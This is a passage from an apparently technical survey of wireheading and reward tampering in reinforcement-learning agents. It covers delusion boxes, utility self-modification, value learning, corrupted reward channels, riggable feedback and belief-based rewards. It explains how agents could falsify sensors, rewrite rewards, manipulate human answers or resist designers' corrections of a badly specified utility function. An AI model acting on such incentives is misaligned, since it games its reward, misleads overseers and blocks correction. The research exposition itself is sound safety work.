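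By 2014 Hibbard had moved some way towards this view. He wrote in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* that an agent's model is always approximate, because its history and computing resources are limited. The utility it computes from the model therefore only approximates an ideal utility function that expresses what the designers intend. He wrote that this gap could lead to behavior that violates their intention. The remark concerns small errors that an agent might make all the time, which are harder to spot than a pistol in place of a hair dryer.

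### Rewarding a fact instead of a correct guess

Hibbard gives examples rather than a general proof. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, note that he shows how model-based utility functions solve the delusion box problem only for specific cases. Unlike most practical goals, both of his examples reward information directly, because they reward the agent for guessing a variable it cannot change. Someone who buys a cleaning robot wants the floor to be clean, and does not much care whether the robot can guess the floor's condition.

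Suppose the second world keeps its dynamics, but the agent now scores 1 whenever $s$ is true. Suppose also that $s$ is as likely to be true as false and that the agent cannot influence it. If the agent looks, it will next expect a score of either 0.875 or 0.125, depending on what it sees, and these average 0.5. If it turns on the box, it also expects 0.5, so it is indifferent between the two. Turning on the box gains it nothing, because the score depends on $s$, but doing so no longer carries the penalty that kept Hibbard's agents watching.

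Giving the agent some control over $s$ restores part of the penalty. Suppose it can give up 0.2 points to make $s$ true for the next step. An agent that has not looked should do so, for an expected score of 0.8. An agent that has looked should do so only when $s$ was false, expecting 0.8 in that case and 0.875 when $s$ was true. Its average is 0.8375, so looking adds 0.0375 to its expected score for this decision. If making $s$ true takes less than 0.125 points, the agent should do it whatever it sees, and looking adds nothing.

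The same holds for any planner with a correct model. An observation that takes no effort never lowers the planner's expected utility, and raises it only if the observation might change what the planner does. Hibbard's guessing games favor observing because every observation bears on the next guess. But a cleaning robot will leave its lens dirty if wiping it takes more effort than the information is worth.

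Hibbard identifies one case in which even his own agents place no extra value on further observations. Once an agent has learned a model of a deterministic environment, it can predict the state without observing it. In the second example, this would happen if $s$ never flipped, or flipped on a schedule the agent knew. The agent would then guess correctly with probability 1 whether the box is on or off.

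This indifference would be harmless if the agent's model were certain to be right. If the model is slightly wrong, the agent must keep observing to find out, but its formula assigns no value to finding out because the agent plans as though $q_0$ were true. An agent that planned with several possible models would still assign some value to checking which was correct.

### Why the agent keeps its utility function

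Scoring the right hidden variable removes the gain from falsifying observations, but an agent that can edit its own code could still raise its score by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Hibbard concludes in the 2012 paper that agents offered the chance to modify their utility functions will not take it, "under some usual assumptions".

The agent can rewrite its utility function, but it evaluates that action, like any other, with the utility function it has now. Suppose it considers replacing its current function $u$ with $u'$. After the change, it would choose the actions that are best according to $u'$. Those actions can score at most as high under $u$ as the actions that are best according to $u$, so making the change is never better, by $u$, than declining it.

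The cleaning robot, for example, would refuse to switch from scoring the room to scoring the camera image, because it predicts that it would then tape over its camera and leave the room dirty. In his 2013 note, Hibbard applies the same reasoning to himself. He avoids methamphetamine because addiction would stop him from valuing his health and his wife.

The main assumption is that the agent evaluates the change with its current utility function. The agent must also foresee how the change would alter its later actions. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, point out that Hibbard also assumes the agent modifies itself only when it has a strict incentive to do so. Without that condition, his proposition shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent's code alone, and another policy with an equal score might not.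 They note that this is weaker than the assurance a designer wants, which is that things cannot go wrong.

Everitt and colleagues close this gap by comparing three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent judges each future by the utility function it will have by then, so it does best by switching to a function that always returns 1. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but overlooks how self-modification affects its later choices, so it is indifferent to modifying itself and might damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how self-modification will affect its later choices. Everitt and colleagues prove that every optimal policy for a realistic agent makes only harmless modifications, however it breaks ties. Hibbard's weaker proposition also holds for ignorant agents, so it doesn't rule out accidental self-damage.

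Their running example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface with a bug that lets a certain command set the agent's utility to 1 forever. The hedonistic version types the command. The realistic version does not, because its current utility function values winning and the command would make it stop trying to win. The theorem protects the utility function but not its input, so it does not stop the realistic version from hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened. Hibbard hopes to protect the input by scoring hidden states.

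Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent will protect even a badly specified utility function, resisting its designers if they try to correct it. This is a problem given the rebinding calculation, because an agent that has bound its specification to $o$ expects a correction to reduce its future utility. An agent bound to $s$ refuses to become a self-deluder for the same reason.

### Scoring futures by modeled people

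A designer who cannot describe the goal variable might let people judge possible futures instead. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* develops this option in two stages. The first agent only learns, by watching people deal with many "surrogate" agents, which Hibbard assumes are safe and about as capable as humans. It then reports a model of the world that includes the people in it. A second agent uses this model to act in the world. It scores a possible future by asking the modeled people to rate their lives in that future between 0 and 1, then averaging the ratings in a way that gives extra weight to improving the lowest ones.

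Hibbard saw that this design allows a different kind of tampering. If the people in each imagined future rate that future, the agent can raise its score by making them easier to please. He therefore has each future rated by the modeled people as they were at the start. He also fixes the list of people at the start, so the agent can't raise its score by creating new, more contented ones.

The raters now have to judge a future they do not live in, so Hibbard gives them an interactive tour of it, with images and sounds that the model generates. He concedes that they would be visualizing this future and not experiencing it first-hand. This weakness gives the agent a reason to produce futures that look good on the tour. Judgments about the world would again depend on what an observer sees and hears, although the observer is now a simulated person.

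Another drawback of fixing the raters is that real people change their minds and new people are born. Hibbard suggests that the agent should periodically redefine its utility function, and notes that the proofs against self-modification do not apply here. Those proofs assume that the agent chooses its new utility function, while these updates would happen whether or not they score well under the current function. In MIRI's interview *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he says that a utility maximizer could delete the updates from its own definition because they are counterproductive to its current utility function.

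His remedy is the "self-modeling agent" of the 2014 paper. After each step, this agent calculates how much utility has followed each of its past actions and adds these values to its history, alongside its observations. It then learns a single model of both the environment and its own value calculations, and takes the action with the highest predicted value. Since the updates are part of what the agent models, they no longer conflict with its definition.

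The design is circular because the figures depend on the utility function, which depends on the model, which the agent learns partly from the figures. Hibbard breaks the circle by computing utility from the model of an earlier time step. The change also means, though his paper does not discuss it, that the agent maximizes a predicted number that its own machinery will write into its history. If the agent learned that some action would corrupt that machinery and inflate the number, it could value that action, much as a hedonistic chess player values the command to set its utility to 1.

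## Learning the utility of states from a reward that can be falsified

An agent that scores hidden states needs a utility function over them, which Hibbard leaves to the designer. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the designer may be unable to write one. The goal may be vague, such as making humans happy. The function also has to work on the agent's internal description of the state, which people may be unable to read if it is stored in a neural network. Reward avoids both problems, because a person can reward a robot for a clean room without defining "clean" or knowing how the robot represents it. Everitt and Hutter therefore keep the reward, but have the agent treat it as evidence about which states are good. The agent can still gain by falsifying this evidence, so they also restrict its actions.

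### A pool of candidate utility functions

The proposal builds on Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey's "value learner" has a pool of candidate utility functions instead of a single one. The designer supplies a rule $P(U \mid h)$ that gives the probability of each candidate $U$ after a history $h$. This means the designer has to decide what counts as evidence about the goal, but not what the goal is. The value of an action $a$ is

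$$V(a)=\sum_{h}P(h\mid a)\sum_{U}P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ runs over complete future histories. The agent weights the candidates by what it will believe at the end of each history, not by what it believes now.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains this choice with a drone that delivers a sandwich and does not know whether its customer is at home or at work. Suppose the two are equally likely, delivering to the right address scores 1, and finding out where the customer is subtracts 0.1. A drone that scores by its future beliefs expects 0.9 if it finds out and 0.5 if it guesses, so it finds out. If it used its present beliefs, it would score either address at 0.5 whatever it learned, so finding out would only lower its score by 0.1.

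Scoring by future beliefs also lets an agent gain by influencing what it will later believe. If home is closer and the customer's message determines which destination the drone believes is correct, the drone could score higher by getting the customer to write "home". Everitt and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on reward tampering, call this feedback tampering. One of their hypothetical agents receives wireless updates to its reward function from the manufacturer, and writes its own update that makes the reward always maximal.

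*Value learners & wireheading* cites Dewey's point that an agent with a well-behaved probability rule cannot deliberately raise the probability of one candidate. Such a rule is hard to find when the evidence comes from people the agent can influence. The post suggests asking whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains, and finds that a straightforward version of Dewey's learner might.

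The post also points out that the inner sum in the formula is itself a function of the history, so Dewey's learner is a utility maximizer with a complicated utility function. If that function depends only on what the sensors report, this agent is vulnerable to the delusion box, as the others are.

### Inner reward and observed reward

Everitt and Hutter study an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. The action leads to a state $s$, which includes the condition of the agent's sensors. A "principal", such as a chess referee, sees the state and sends the inner reward $\check r = u^*(s)$, where $u^*$ is the true utility function. The agent receives only the observed reward

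$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

The self-delusion function $d_s$ works like the delusion box's program, but acts only on the reward. If the agent reprograms the sensor to report a win every time, $d_s$ returns 1 regardless of what the referee sends.

The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability of then observing reward $r$. $C$ concerns the goal. It starts with a prior $C(u)$ over the candidate utility functions, which implies a probability that the true one gives state $s$ the value $r$:

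$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

After observing $r$ in state $s$, the agent drops every candidate that gives $s$ a value other than $r$ and rescales the probabilities of the rest to get the posterior $C(u \mid s, r)$. This update assumes that the agent knows the state and that only the reward can be falsified. It therefore doesn't cover a robot that has taped a picture over its camera and lost track of the room.

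### Why the unconstrained learner throws the game

Following Dewey, the agent scores each action by the beliefs it will have after seeing the reward:

$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{r}B(r\mid s)\Big[\sum_{u}u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r)\Big]$$

Every candidate that survives the update gives $s$ a utility of exactly $r$, so their average is also $r$. The formula then reduces to

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,r}B(s\mid a)\,B(r\mid s)\,r$$

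which is the value function of an ordinary reward maximizer. Calling the reward evidence has changed nothing about how the agent behaves.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the result with a chess player that can end in a neutral position or a lost one. The player considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one, $u_1$, assigns −1 to a loss and has probability 2/3, while $u_2$ assigns +1 to a loss and has probability 1/3. The player can also set its sensor as it likes.

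If the player loses and fixes the sensor at 1, only $u_2$ fits what it observes. It will then be certain that losing is worth 1, so this plan has a value of 1, while the neutral position has a value of 0. Although the player starts out thinking that losing is probably bad, it loses on purpose because it will afterwards have evidence that losing is good.

### Permitting only consistent actions

When the sensor works, $B$ and $C$ should assign the same probability to each reward, since the observed reward is then the inner one. Everitt and Hutter use this to detect tampering. They call an action consistency-preserving if, for every reward $r$ and every state $s$ that the action might lead to,

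$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

and they let the agent choose only among such actions.

In the lost position with the sensor fixed at 1, the player is certain to observe a reward of 1, so $B(r{=}1 \mid s)=1$. But $C(r{=}1 \mid s)$ is only 1/3, the probability of $u_2$, so the rule excludes the action. (A player with no idea which positions are wins might spread its belief evenly over the rewards −1, 0 and 1, which would also give a $C$ of 1/3 and exclude the action.) The rule allows losing with a working sensor, but that has a value of $\tfrac23(-1)+\tfrac13(1)=-\tfrac13$, so the player prefers the neutral position.

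The agent only compares two probabilities, so the designer does not have to list the actions that count as tampering or find the part of the agent's state description that represents the sensor.

The proof that this removes the gain from tampering is short. For a permitted action, $C(r \mid s)$ can replace $B(r \mid s)$, and Bayes' rule expands the posterior:

$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,\frac{C(u)\,C(r\mid s,u)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u)$$

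The two factors $C(r \mid s)$ cancel, and the probabilities $C(r \mid s,u)$ add up to 1 over all rewards. Putting the result into the value function gives

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward has dropped out. What remains is the expected utility of the state, under the agent's present beliefs about what is good.

In the middle step, the agent's expected future belief in each utility function equals its present belief. This is closely related to conservation of expected ethics, a principle from *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015). The agent can learn, but it can't predict in which direction its beliefs will change. The same was true of the cleaning robot's belief about the room, since the possible values of that belief after an image averaged to its value before the image.

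The earlier equality with reward maximization holds for every action, including the permitted ones. The new agent is therefore a reward maximizer with a shorter list of options, and its safety depends on what the list leaves out. Everitt and Hutter ask how well the result survives if $B$ and $C$ match only approximately. For a single step, the same algebra gives an answer: the most the agent can gain from a mismatch in state $s$ is

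$$\sum_r \big[B(r\mid s)-C(r\mid s)\big]\,r$$

If the rule tolerated a 0.05 shift in probability from reward −1 to reward 1, tampering could add at most 0.1 to an action's value. That incentive is small, but enough to determine the choice between actions that are otherwise about equally good.

Everitt and Hutter reject the seemingly simpler approach of having the agent maximize the final formula directly, with no restriction on its actions, because of problems that arise over many steps. The agent would learn nothing about its goal if $C$ never changed, but changing $C$ with each reward would give the agent a reason to stop itself from learning, just as a realistic agent resists correction.

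### A test with twenty states

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states. Each state combined one of five inner states with one of four sensor conditions: working, reversing the sign of the reward, stuck at −3, or stuck at 3. Rewards were whole numbers from −3 to 3, and there were ten candidate utility functions. The agents could move directly to any state.

The reward maximizer always went to a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The consistency-preserving agent first worked out $C$ from $B$, using two states known to have working sensors, and then chose among the permitted actions. Under most settings, every permitted action led to a working sensor. The sign-reversing sensor usually failed the test only because the prior over the ten functions was asymmetric.

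The simulation checks the algebra. Everitt and Hutter built $B$ from a prior over the same ten functions and a correct description of each sensor fault, which guaranteed that a matching $C$ existed. A designer working with a learned model does not have that guarantee.

### What the designer still has to supply

The theorem requires a $C$ that agrees with $B$ in every state where the sensor works. Everitt and Hutter suggest that, for a finite pool of utility functions, the designer find a few states where the sensor is certain to work, perhaps by running the agent in situations where it could not have tampered. Each such state gives linear equations for the unknown probabilities $C(u)$. In the chess example, the lost position is enough, because $B(r{=}1 \mid s)=1/3$ there implies $C(u_2)=1/3$. The neutral position doesn't help, because both candidate utility functions give it 0. With ten functions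 and seven possible rewards, the designer needs at least two states, and two well-chosen states were enough in the simulation.

They leave open what to do when the pool is infinite or when no mixture of the candidates reproduces $B$. They also consider starting from $C$ and deriving $B$, but this requires a description of how every state distorts the reward. A designer with that description could tell the agent to maximize the inner reward and would not need the restriction.

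The pool of candidate utility functions can include one that gives each state the reward that the sensor would report there. This candidate favors tampering directly, and no reward can count against it because it always agrees with the sensor. It is the learned counterpart of binding a specification to the observation $o$ instead of the hidden state. Everitt and Hutter can exclude it by allowing only utility functions that ignore the condition of the sensor, but someone then has to separate the sensor from the rest of the state description, which the consistency test was supposed to make unnecessary. To avoid this, they suggest making utility a sum over many small pieces of the state description, so that a sensor occupying few pieces has little effect. This works only if people care equally about roughly equal parts of the world, and if the agent's description is laid out somewhat like the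 world.

Everitt and Hutter also assume that at least one action passes the test. The condition covers every state that an action might lead to, however unlikely. If mopping has one chance in a million of splashing the sensor and making it report a clean room, mopping fails the test under a strict reading. An agent that assigns some probability to every kind of accident might have no permitted action left. Everitt and Hutter ask whether the condition could hold on average over states instead. That would allow mopping, but a fault that inflates reward in one state could then cancel a fault that lowers it in another.

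### Sensors that fail by themselves

The remaining assumption is that the sensor works unless the agent deliberately interferes with it. Everitt and Hutter need this assumption to show that the agent learns the right utility function. An agent with no reason to tamper leaves the sensor alone, so the observed reward stays equal to the inner one. They call the assumption very natural because people who train agents with rewards already take it for granted.

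A year later, both of them worked on a paper that drops it, *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) consider a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. They prove that an agent cannot learn the true reward if any kind of corruption is possible, because every world then has a mirror image in which good states are bad and the sensor compensates. The agent observes exactly the same rewards in both worlds, and loses in one whatever it gains in the other.

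They then make the problem easier by limiting the number of corrupt states and making high rewards common. Even so, they construct cases in which an agent that maximizes expected true reward, and uses observed reward only as evidence, does almost as badly as possible. With ten states that might be corrupt, it can lose 0.9 of a possible 1 at every step. The agent fails without trying to corrupt its evidence, because it learns about each state's reward only while it is in that state and so never gets evidence that the observed reward there is too high.

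The consistency test would rule out the shower if the designer had derived $C$ from states in a laboratory where the sensor worked. If the designer had mistakenly included the shower among those states, $C$ might reflect the fault and the test would permit the shower.

Everitt and colleagues propose letting the agent learn about a state from other states, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is useful. When at most $q$ states are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if it can observe each one from a state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states. With one corrupt state, three viewpoints are enough, because the two uncorrupted ones agree and form a majority. This approach changes the evidence the agent receives rather than specifying a better $C$.

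### Unbiased learning that an agent can still manipulate

Conservation of expected ethics rules out biased learning, but an agent can manipulate its evidence without biasing its learning. The forum post *Conservation of Expected Ethics isn't enough* describes an AI that learns its values by asking people questions. The AI could build a robot that randomly rewires people to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite. If the two answers were equally likely to begin with, neither robot changes the AI's expected belief.

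The consistency test has the same gap. Suppose the chess player's sensor ignored the referee in the lost position and reported 1 a third of the time and −1 otherwise. The probabilities would match $C$ exactly, and the player would learn its goal from a random number. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ were equally likely, a sensor that reversed the referee's verdict would pass as well. With the original odds of 2/3 and 1/3 it fails, because $B(r{=}1 \mid s)$ would be 2/3 and $C(r{=}1 \mid s)$ only 1/3. (Everitt and Hutter list this reversal, and a sensor stuck at 0, as permitted throughout their example, but by their own definition both pass only in the neutral position.)

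They acknowledge that the agent could tamper by accident, but reply that tampering usually takes effort and that altering a signal never makes it more informative. This is a good reason to expect the agent to avoid a random sensor. It is a weaker reason to expect the agent to avoid a reversed one, because reversal preserves all the information and changes only what the agent takes the signal to mean.

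Reversal can even make reward easier to get. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes another chess player. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the player can swap the rewards without swapping the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the swap conserves expected ethics. But the player now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

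They call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions cannot shift the expected result, which is the conservation principle again. They call it uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine the reward function and the agent's actions can only reveal it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the coin toss is unriggable and still influenceable.

The main example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1, and accepts the first answer. If the parents are certain to agree, asking only uncovers a fact. If their answers are independent, the choice of parent can change the outcome, but the child can't predict how. If the child knows that one will say "banker" and the other "doctor", it can choose its career by choosing whom to ask.

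Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version, in which each move subtracts 0.1 from the reward and the father stands closer than the mother. They treated the mother's answer as correct. For comparison, they trained a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if the agent followed a fixed plan to go and ask her.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
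|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, though it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| independent answers | asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the standard agent could predict that both parents would say "doctor", but its goal still gives half its weight to "banker" until it hears the answer, so it avoids asking. In the third row, the agent's learning is unriggable, but it still loses half the available reward because it treats the nearer parent's answer as being as good as the farther parent's.

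The counterfactual agent gains nothing by avoiding or arranging an answer, because its goal depends on what would have happened under the fixed plan. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to telling an agent to maximize the reward that people would have written in an envelope if they had never turned the agent on. The agent can write its own message, but it learns nothing by doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

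Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent is running, so in practice designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal beforehand. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "asking" and "parent" that the agent can apply to its own model of the world.

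## Rewards computed from the agent's beliefs, analysed with causal diagrams

In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, the agent always knows the position on the board, and only its reward can be false. A robot that has taped over its camera may also lose track of the room. Everitt and colleagues cover this case in their 2019 paper on reward tampering (revised in 2021). They use causal influence diagrams to find what any agent of a given design could gain by influencing, whereas Hibbard worked through two small examples. They conclude that computing reward from the agent's beliefs can remove the motive to falsify observations, under certain assumptions about the agent's world model and the program that turns beliefs into a reward.

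### A gridworld with fake diamonds

Their diagram has two variables for the world at each time step. $S_t$ contains the features that matter for the task, such as the positions of some diamonds, and $\Theta^O_t$ describes how the observation depends on them:

$$O_t = O(S_t;\,\Theta^O_t)$$

A robot changes how its camera image depends on the room whenever it turns its head, so Everitt and colleagues count a change as tampering only if it goes beyond the range the designer intended. They refer to task features instead of the whole state of the world because a camera always shows whatever is in front of it, even if that is a picture held up to the lens. The picture doesn't change how the image depends on the whole state, but it does change how the image depends on the room.

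If a program computes the reward from the observation alone, the diagram contains the path action → $\Theta^O$ → observation → reward, so tampering may be an instrumental goal.

In their gridworld, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around, and the designer wants diamonds in a goal area. The agent sees only four tiles, above and to the right of it. Its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. Stepping on a special tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, and the fake moves with the agent. A second tile adds fake rocks. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The grid contains one real diamond, so without fakes the agent can earn at most 1 per step. It earns the most by filling all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

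One reason for the agent not to cover the camera is that it uses the same camera to steer. It would therefore benefit from memorizing the route before covering the lens. If the reward program used a separate camera, the agent could cover that one without losing its own view, and its incentive to tamper would be stronger.

When an agent might rewrite its reward program, Everitt and colleagues' simple remedy is to evaluate every future state with the current program. In the 2019 version of their paper, they explain why they do not apply this remedy to the camera, which would mean scoring each future state as today's uncovered camera would show it. The reward program runs on a nearby computer, so a designer can give the agent a copy to run on any imagined input, but nobody has a comparable program for computing a camera's image from the state of a room.

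### Rewarding the whole history

Another remedy is to let the reward depend on the full history of actions and observations. Everitt and colleagues show that this works in principle whenever some deterministic policy, a fixed rule for choosing each action from the history, reliably does the task. The designer can check the history to see whether the agent has followed that policy so far, and reward it only while it does. In the gridworld, such a function would reward the agent for moving one step up, one step to the right and then standing still, and would give no reward to an agent that detoured to the tampering tiles.

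This construction has no practical use, because anyone who could write down the policy could program the agent to follow it. A useful reward function has to detect when the task is done and leave the agent to find an efficient way of doing it. The designer of the cleaning robot might reward a clean image unless the history includes taping the lens. The robot could then get the reward by hanging a painted screen in front of the camera. The history includes that action too, but the designer has to foresee its effect on the image to rule it out.

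Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, describes a version of AIXI with a utility function over histories and calls writing that function "a strictly harder problem" than supplying rewards. The designer has to fix the function in advance, and any reward scheme is one such function. Heinisch also calls the approach strictly safer, but that can be true only if the designer chooses well, because an agent could exploit some of those reward schemes. A commenter on the post similarly objects that the machine must distinguish real from apparent utility using only sensory data.

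Some utility functions over histories have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter's proof that an optimal policy exists requires the function to be continuous, meaning that a long enough initial part of a history determines its utility to any desired precision. In their example of a discontinuous function, an agent is rewarded only once, the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step $t$ is $1 - 1/t$. Waiting one more step always increases the reward slightly, but waiting forever yields nothing, so no policy is optimal. The goal that a room should eventually become clean and stay clean is also discontinuous, because no finite part of a history determines whether the agent has achieved it. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, even when each reward depends on the agent's belief at that step.

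Wyeth and Hutter show that the designer must also decide how to interpret those of AIXI's candidate programs that stop producing observations partway through. If the designer takes this to mean that the agent has died, they must assign a value to the history that ends there. If they take it to mean only that the program predicts nothing further, the agent can assume the worst possible continuation. Under this pessimistic rule, an algorithm can approximate the best achievable value from below if it can do the same for the utility function. This does not make the agent itself computable.

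### Why an agent cannot expect to fool itself

A belief-based reward is computed from the agent's belief state. Observations matter only because they keep the beliefs connected to the world. In the simplest case, the belief state assigns a probability to each hidden state, and the reward is the average score under those probabilities, as in the first section's formula for model-based utility.

Hibbard showed for two guessing games that such an agent leaves the delusion box alone. A short calculation gives a more general reason. Let $b(s \mid o,a)$ be the agent's belief after action $a$ and observation $o$. Before acting, the agent expects its later belief to earn

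$$\sum_o P(o\mid a)\sum_s b(s\mid o,a)\,u(s)\;=\;\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(s)$$

The two sides are equal because $P(o\mid a)\,b(s\mid o,a)$ is the joint probability of $s$ and $o$, and summing it over all observations gives the probability of $s$. The right-hand side contains no observation, so an action that changes only what the sensors report cannot change the expected score. This holds for any sensors and any number of states, and also for plans with many steps.

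Suppose a robot believes with probability 0.3 that a room is clean. Its camera shows a clean room with probability 0.95 if the room is clean and 0.1 if it is dirty. (All numbers about the room, here and below, are illustrative.) A clean image appears with probability $0.3 \times 0.95 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.355$ and raises the robot's belief to $0.285/0.355$, or about 0.80. A dirty image lowers it to about 0.02. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by how often each image appears, is exactly 0.3.

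A robot that knows it has taped a picture of a clean room over the lens learns nothing about the room from the image, so its probability that the room is clean stays at 0.3.

Now suppose a separate program scores the room from the images without taking the tape into account. It treats the taped picture as an ordinary clean image and scores it 0.80, so the robot gains 0.5 by using the tape. The table adds the option of mopping, which cleans a dirty room with probability 0.8. Both scorers take mopping into account.

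| What the robot does | Expected score from a belief that accounts for the tape | Expected score from a program that ignores the tape |
|---|---|---|
| looks at the room | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| tapes the lens | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| mops, then looks | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| mops, then tapes the lens | 0.86 | 0.98 |

Under the program that ignores the tape, the robot mops and then tapes the lens. If the effort of mopping subtracts more than about 0.18 points, it only tapes the lens. A robot scored by the correct belief would mop unless the effort subtracted more than 0.56 points, and would gain nothing from the tape whether or not it mopped.

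The equation holds when the same model both predicts and interprets the observations, even if that model is false. A robot that mistakes tape for a cleaning method is wrong about the room, but it is not planning to deceive itself.

Engineers often build agents in which these two jobs are less closely tied. A policy learns by practicing inside a world model, and it can find plans that the model scores too highly. Everitt and colleagues call this cheating the world model in the 2019 version of their paper. They argue that the whole system still has no incentive to deceive itself, but that its policy may have an incentive to exploit the model's errors, because the model is part of the policy's environment. They expect this to be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering because it usually makes the agent ineffective. That is reasonable for a plan that simply fails, but a model could also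 be wrong about one feature of the world and accurate enough about the rest to support a capable agent.

### Planning with beliefs without scoring them

Ordinary POMDP planners use beliefs, but this does not protect them against sensor tampering. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) defines their expected reward as the average reward over hidden states, weighted by the belief, which is the same form as a model-based utility. For an ordinary planner, though, this average forecasts a number that something else will deliver, such as a sensor or a person with a button. If the agent can change what delivers the number, an accurate forecast includes the effect of that change.

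In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that such a planner tampers when tampering yields enough reward. The agent has an action called REWIRE, which replaces all its later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. An agent that maximizes expected discounted reward takes this action whatever it believes about the hidden state. For example, let the largest genuine reward be 1 and the constant 2.1, and let each step count for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Rewiring is then worth $2.1/(1-0.9)=21$, while never rewiring is worth at most 10. Nayebi notes that the result also holds for an agent that plans from its full history, because the proof compares only the streams of reward.

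An agent that scored the room with its current utility function would value REWIRE only for its effect on the room. Nayebi instead gives the agent separate utility functions for deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth and avoiding irreversible effects, all of which take priority over the task reward.

A designer who scores beliefs must also choose which record of the belief to use. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents that write down what they believe before each action. The main part of the reward checks the action against the exact belief, which the simulator can verify, and does not use the written line, so under that reward an agent gains nothing by writing down a more favorable belief. A variant also scores the written line. The method aims to stop agents from answering too early, not to prevent tampering, and it relies on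 a simulator that can supply the correct probabilities, which an office does not have.

### Rewards that depend on certainty

The equation for expected scores also assumes that the reward is an average over states. Many researchers use belief-based rewards that are not averages, because they want the agent to gather information. According to *Anytime Incremental $\rho$POMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025), rewards that depend only on the state address uncertainty indirectly, which limits their use for information-gathering tasks. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) describes the usual alternative, which adds a term $\rho(b)$ to the ordinary reward. The term might measure how much the agent's uncertainty has fallen.

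Everitt and colleagues suggest something similar for tasks whose outcome is hard to see. The reward function could reward the agent only when it is clear that the agent has completed the task, which would give the agent a reason to produce histories that reveal the outcome.

This can bring back an incentive to block the camera, even if the robot never holds a mistaken belief. Suppose the robot earns 1 point whenever its belief that the room is clean is at least 0.75, and nothing otherwise. Its belief starts at 0.3, so it has to look or mop to earn anything. Mopping raises its belief to 0.86, which is enough. If it then looks, it has about a 17% chance of seeing a dirty image, which would lower its belief to about 0.25 and lose it the point. The robot therefore expects 1 point if it covers the lens and 0.83 if it looks.

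Raising the threshold to 0.95 makes the robot look once, since a clean image after mopping brings its belief to 0.98. After that, looking again can't increase its reward and could lose it the point.

A convex reward, one whose graph never bends downward, avoids the problem because the average reward over the possible later beliefs is never lower than the reward for the present belief. An average over states is the borderline case, where looking doesn't change the expected score. A threshold isn't convex, and neither is any rule that stops increasing the reward for extra certainty once the agent is sure enough.

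The 2019 version of the paper avoids the difficulty by having the agent use the model to predict future states and score those states directly, rather than the belief it expects to hold later. The two methods agree when the reward is an average, by the equation above, but can give different results when it is not. The 2021 version feeds belief states into the reward function, so a designer who follows it has to check how the reward varies with certainty.

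### Keeping or changing the world model

When rewards are computed from an agent's beliefs, its world model both guides its plans and determines the numbers that the reward function receives. In an example from Everitt and colleagues with two hidden states, one model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and another might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). If the agent switches models and the reward function stays the same, the agent will pursue the opposite goal, even though its environment has not changed.

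How an agent responds to this possibility depends on whether its planning accounts for future changes to its model. A commenter on Heinisch's post gives a small game that distinguishes the two designs. An agent chooses A or B twice. Under its present utility function, AA is worth 10, AB −1, BA 0 and BB 1. Between the two choices, a program will change the function so that AB is worth 10 and AA −1.

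An agent that takes the change into account sees that if it starts with A, it will later choose B, which is worth −1 by its current function, so it starts with B and ends with 1. An agent that ignores the change starts with A, expecting 10, and ends with −1.

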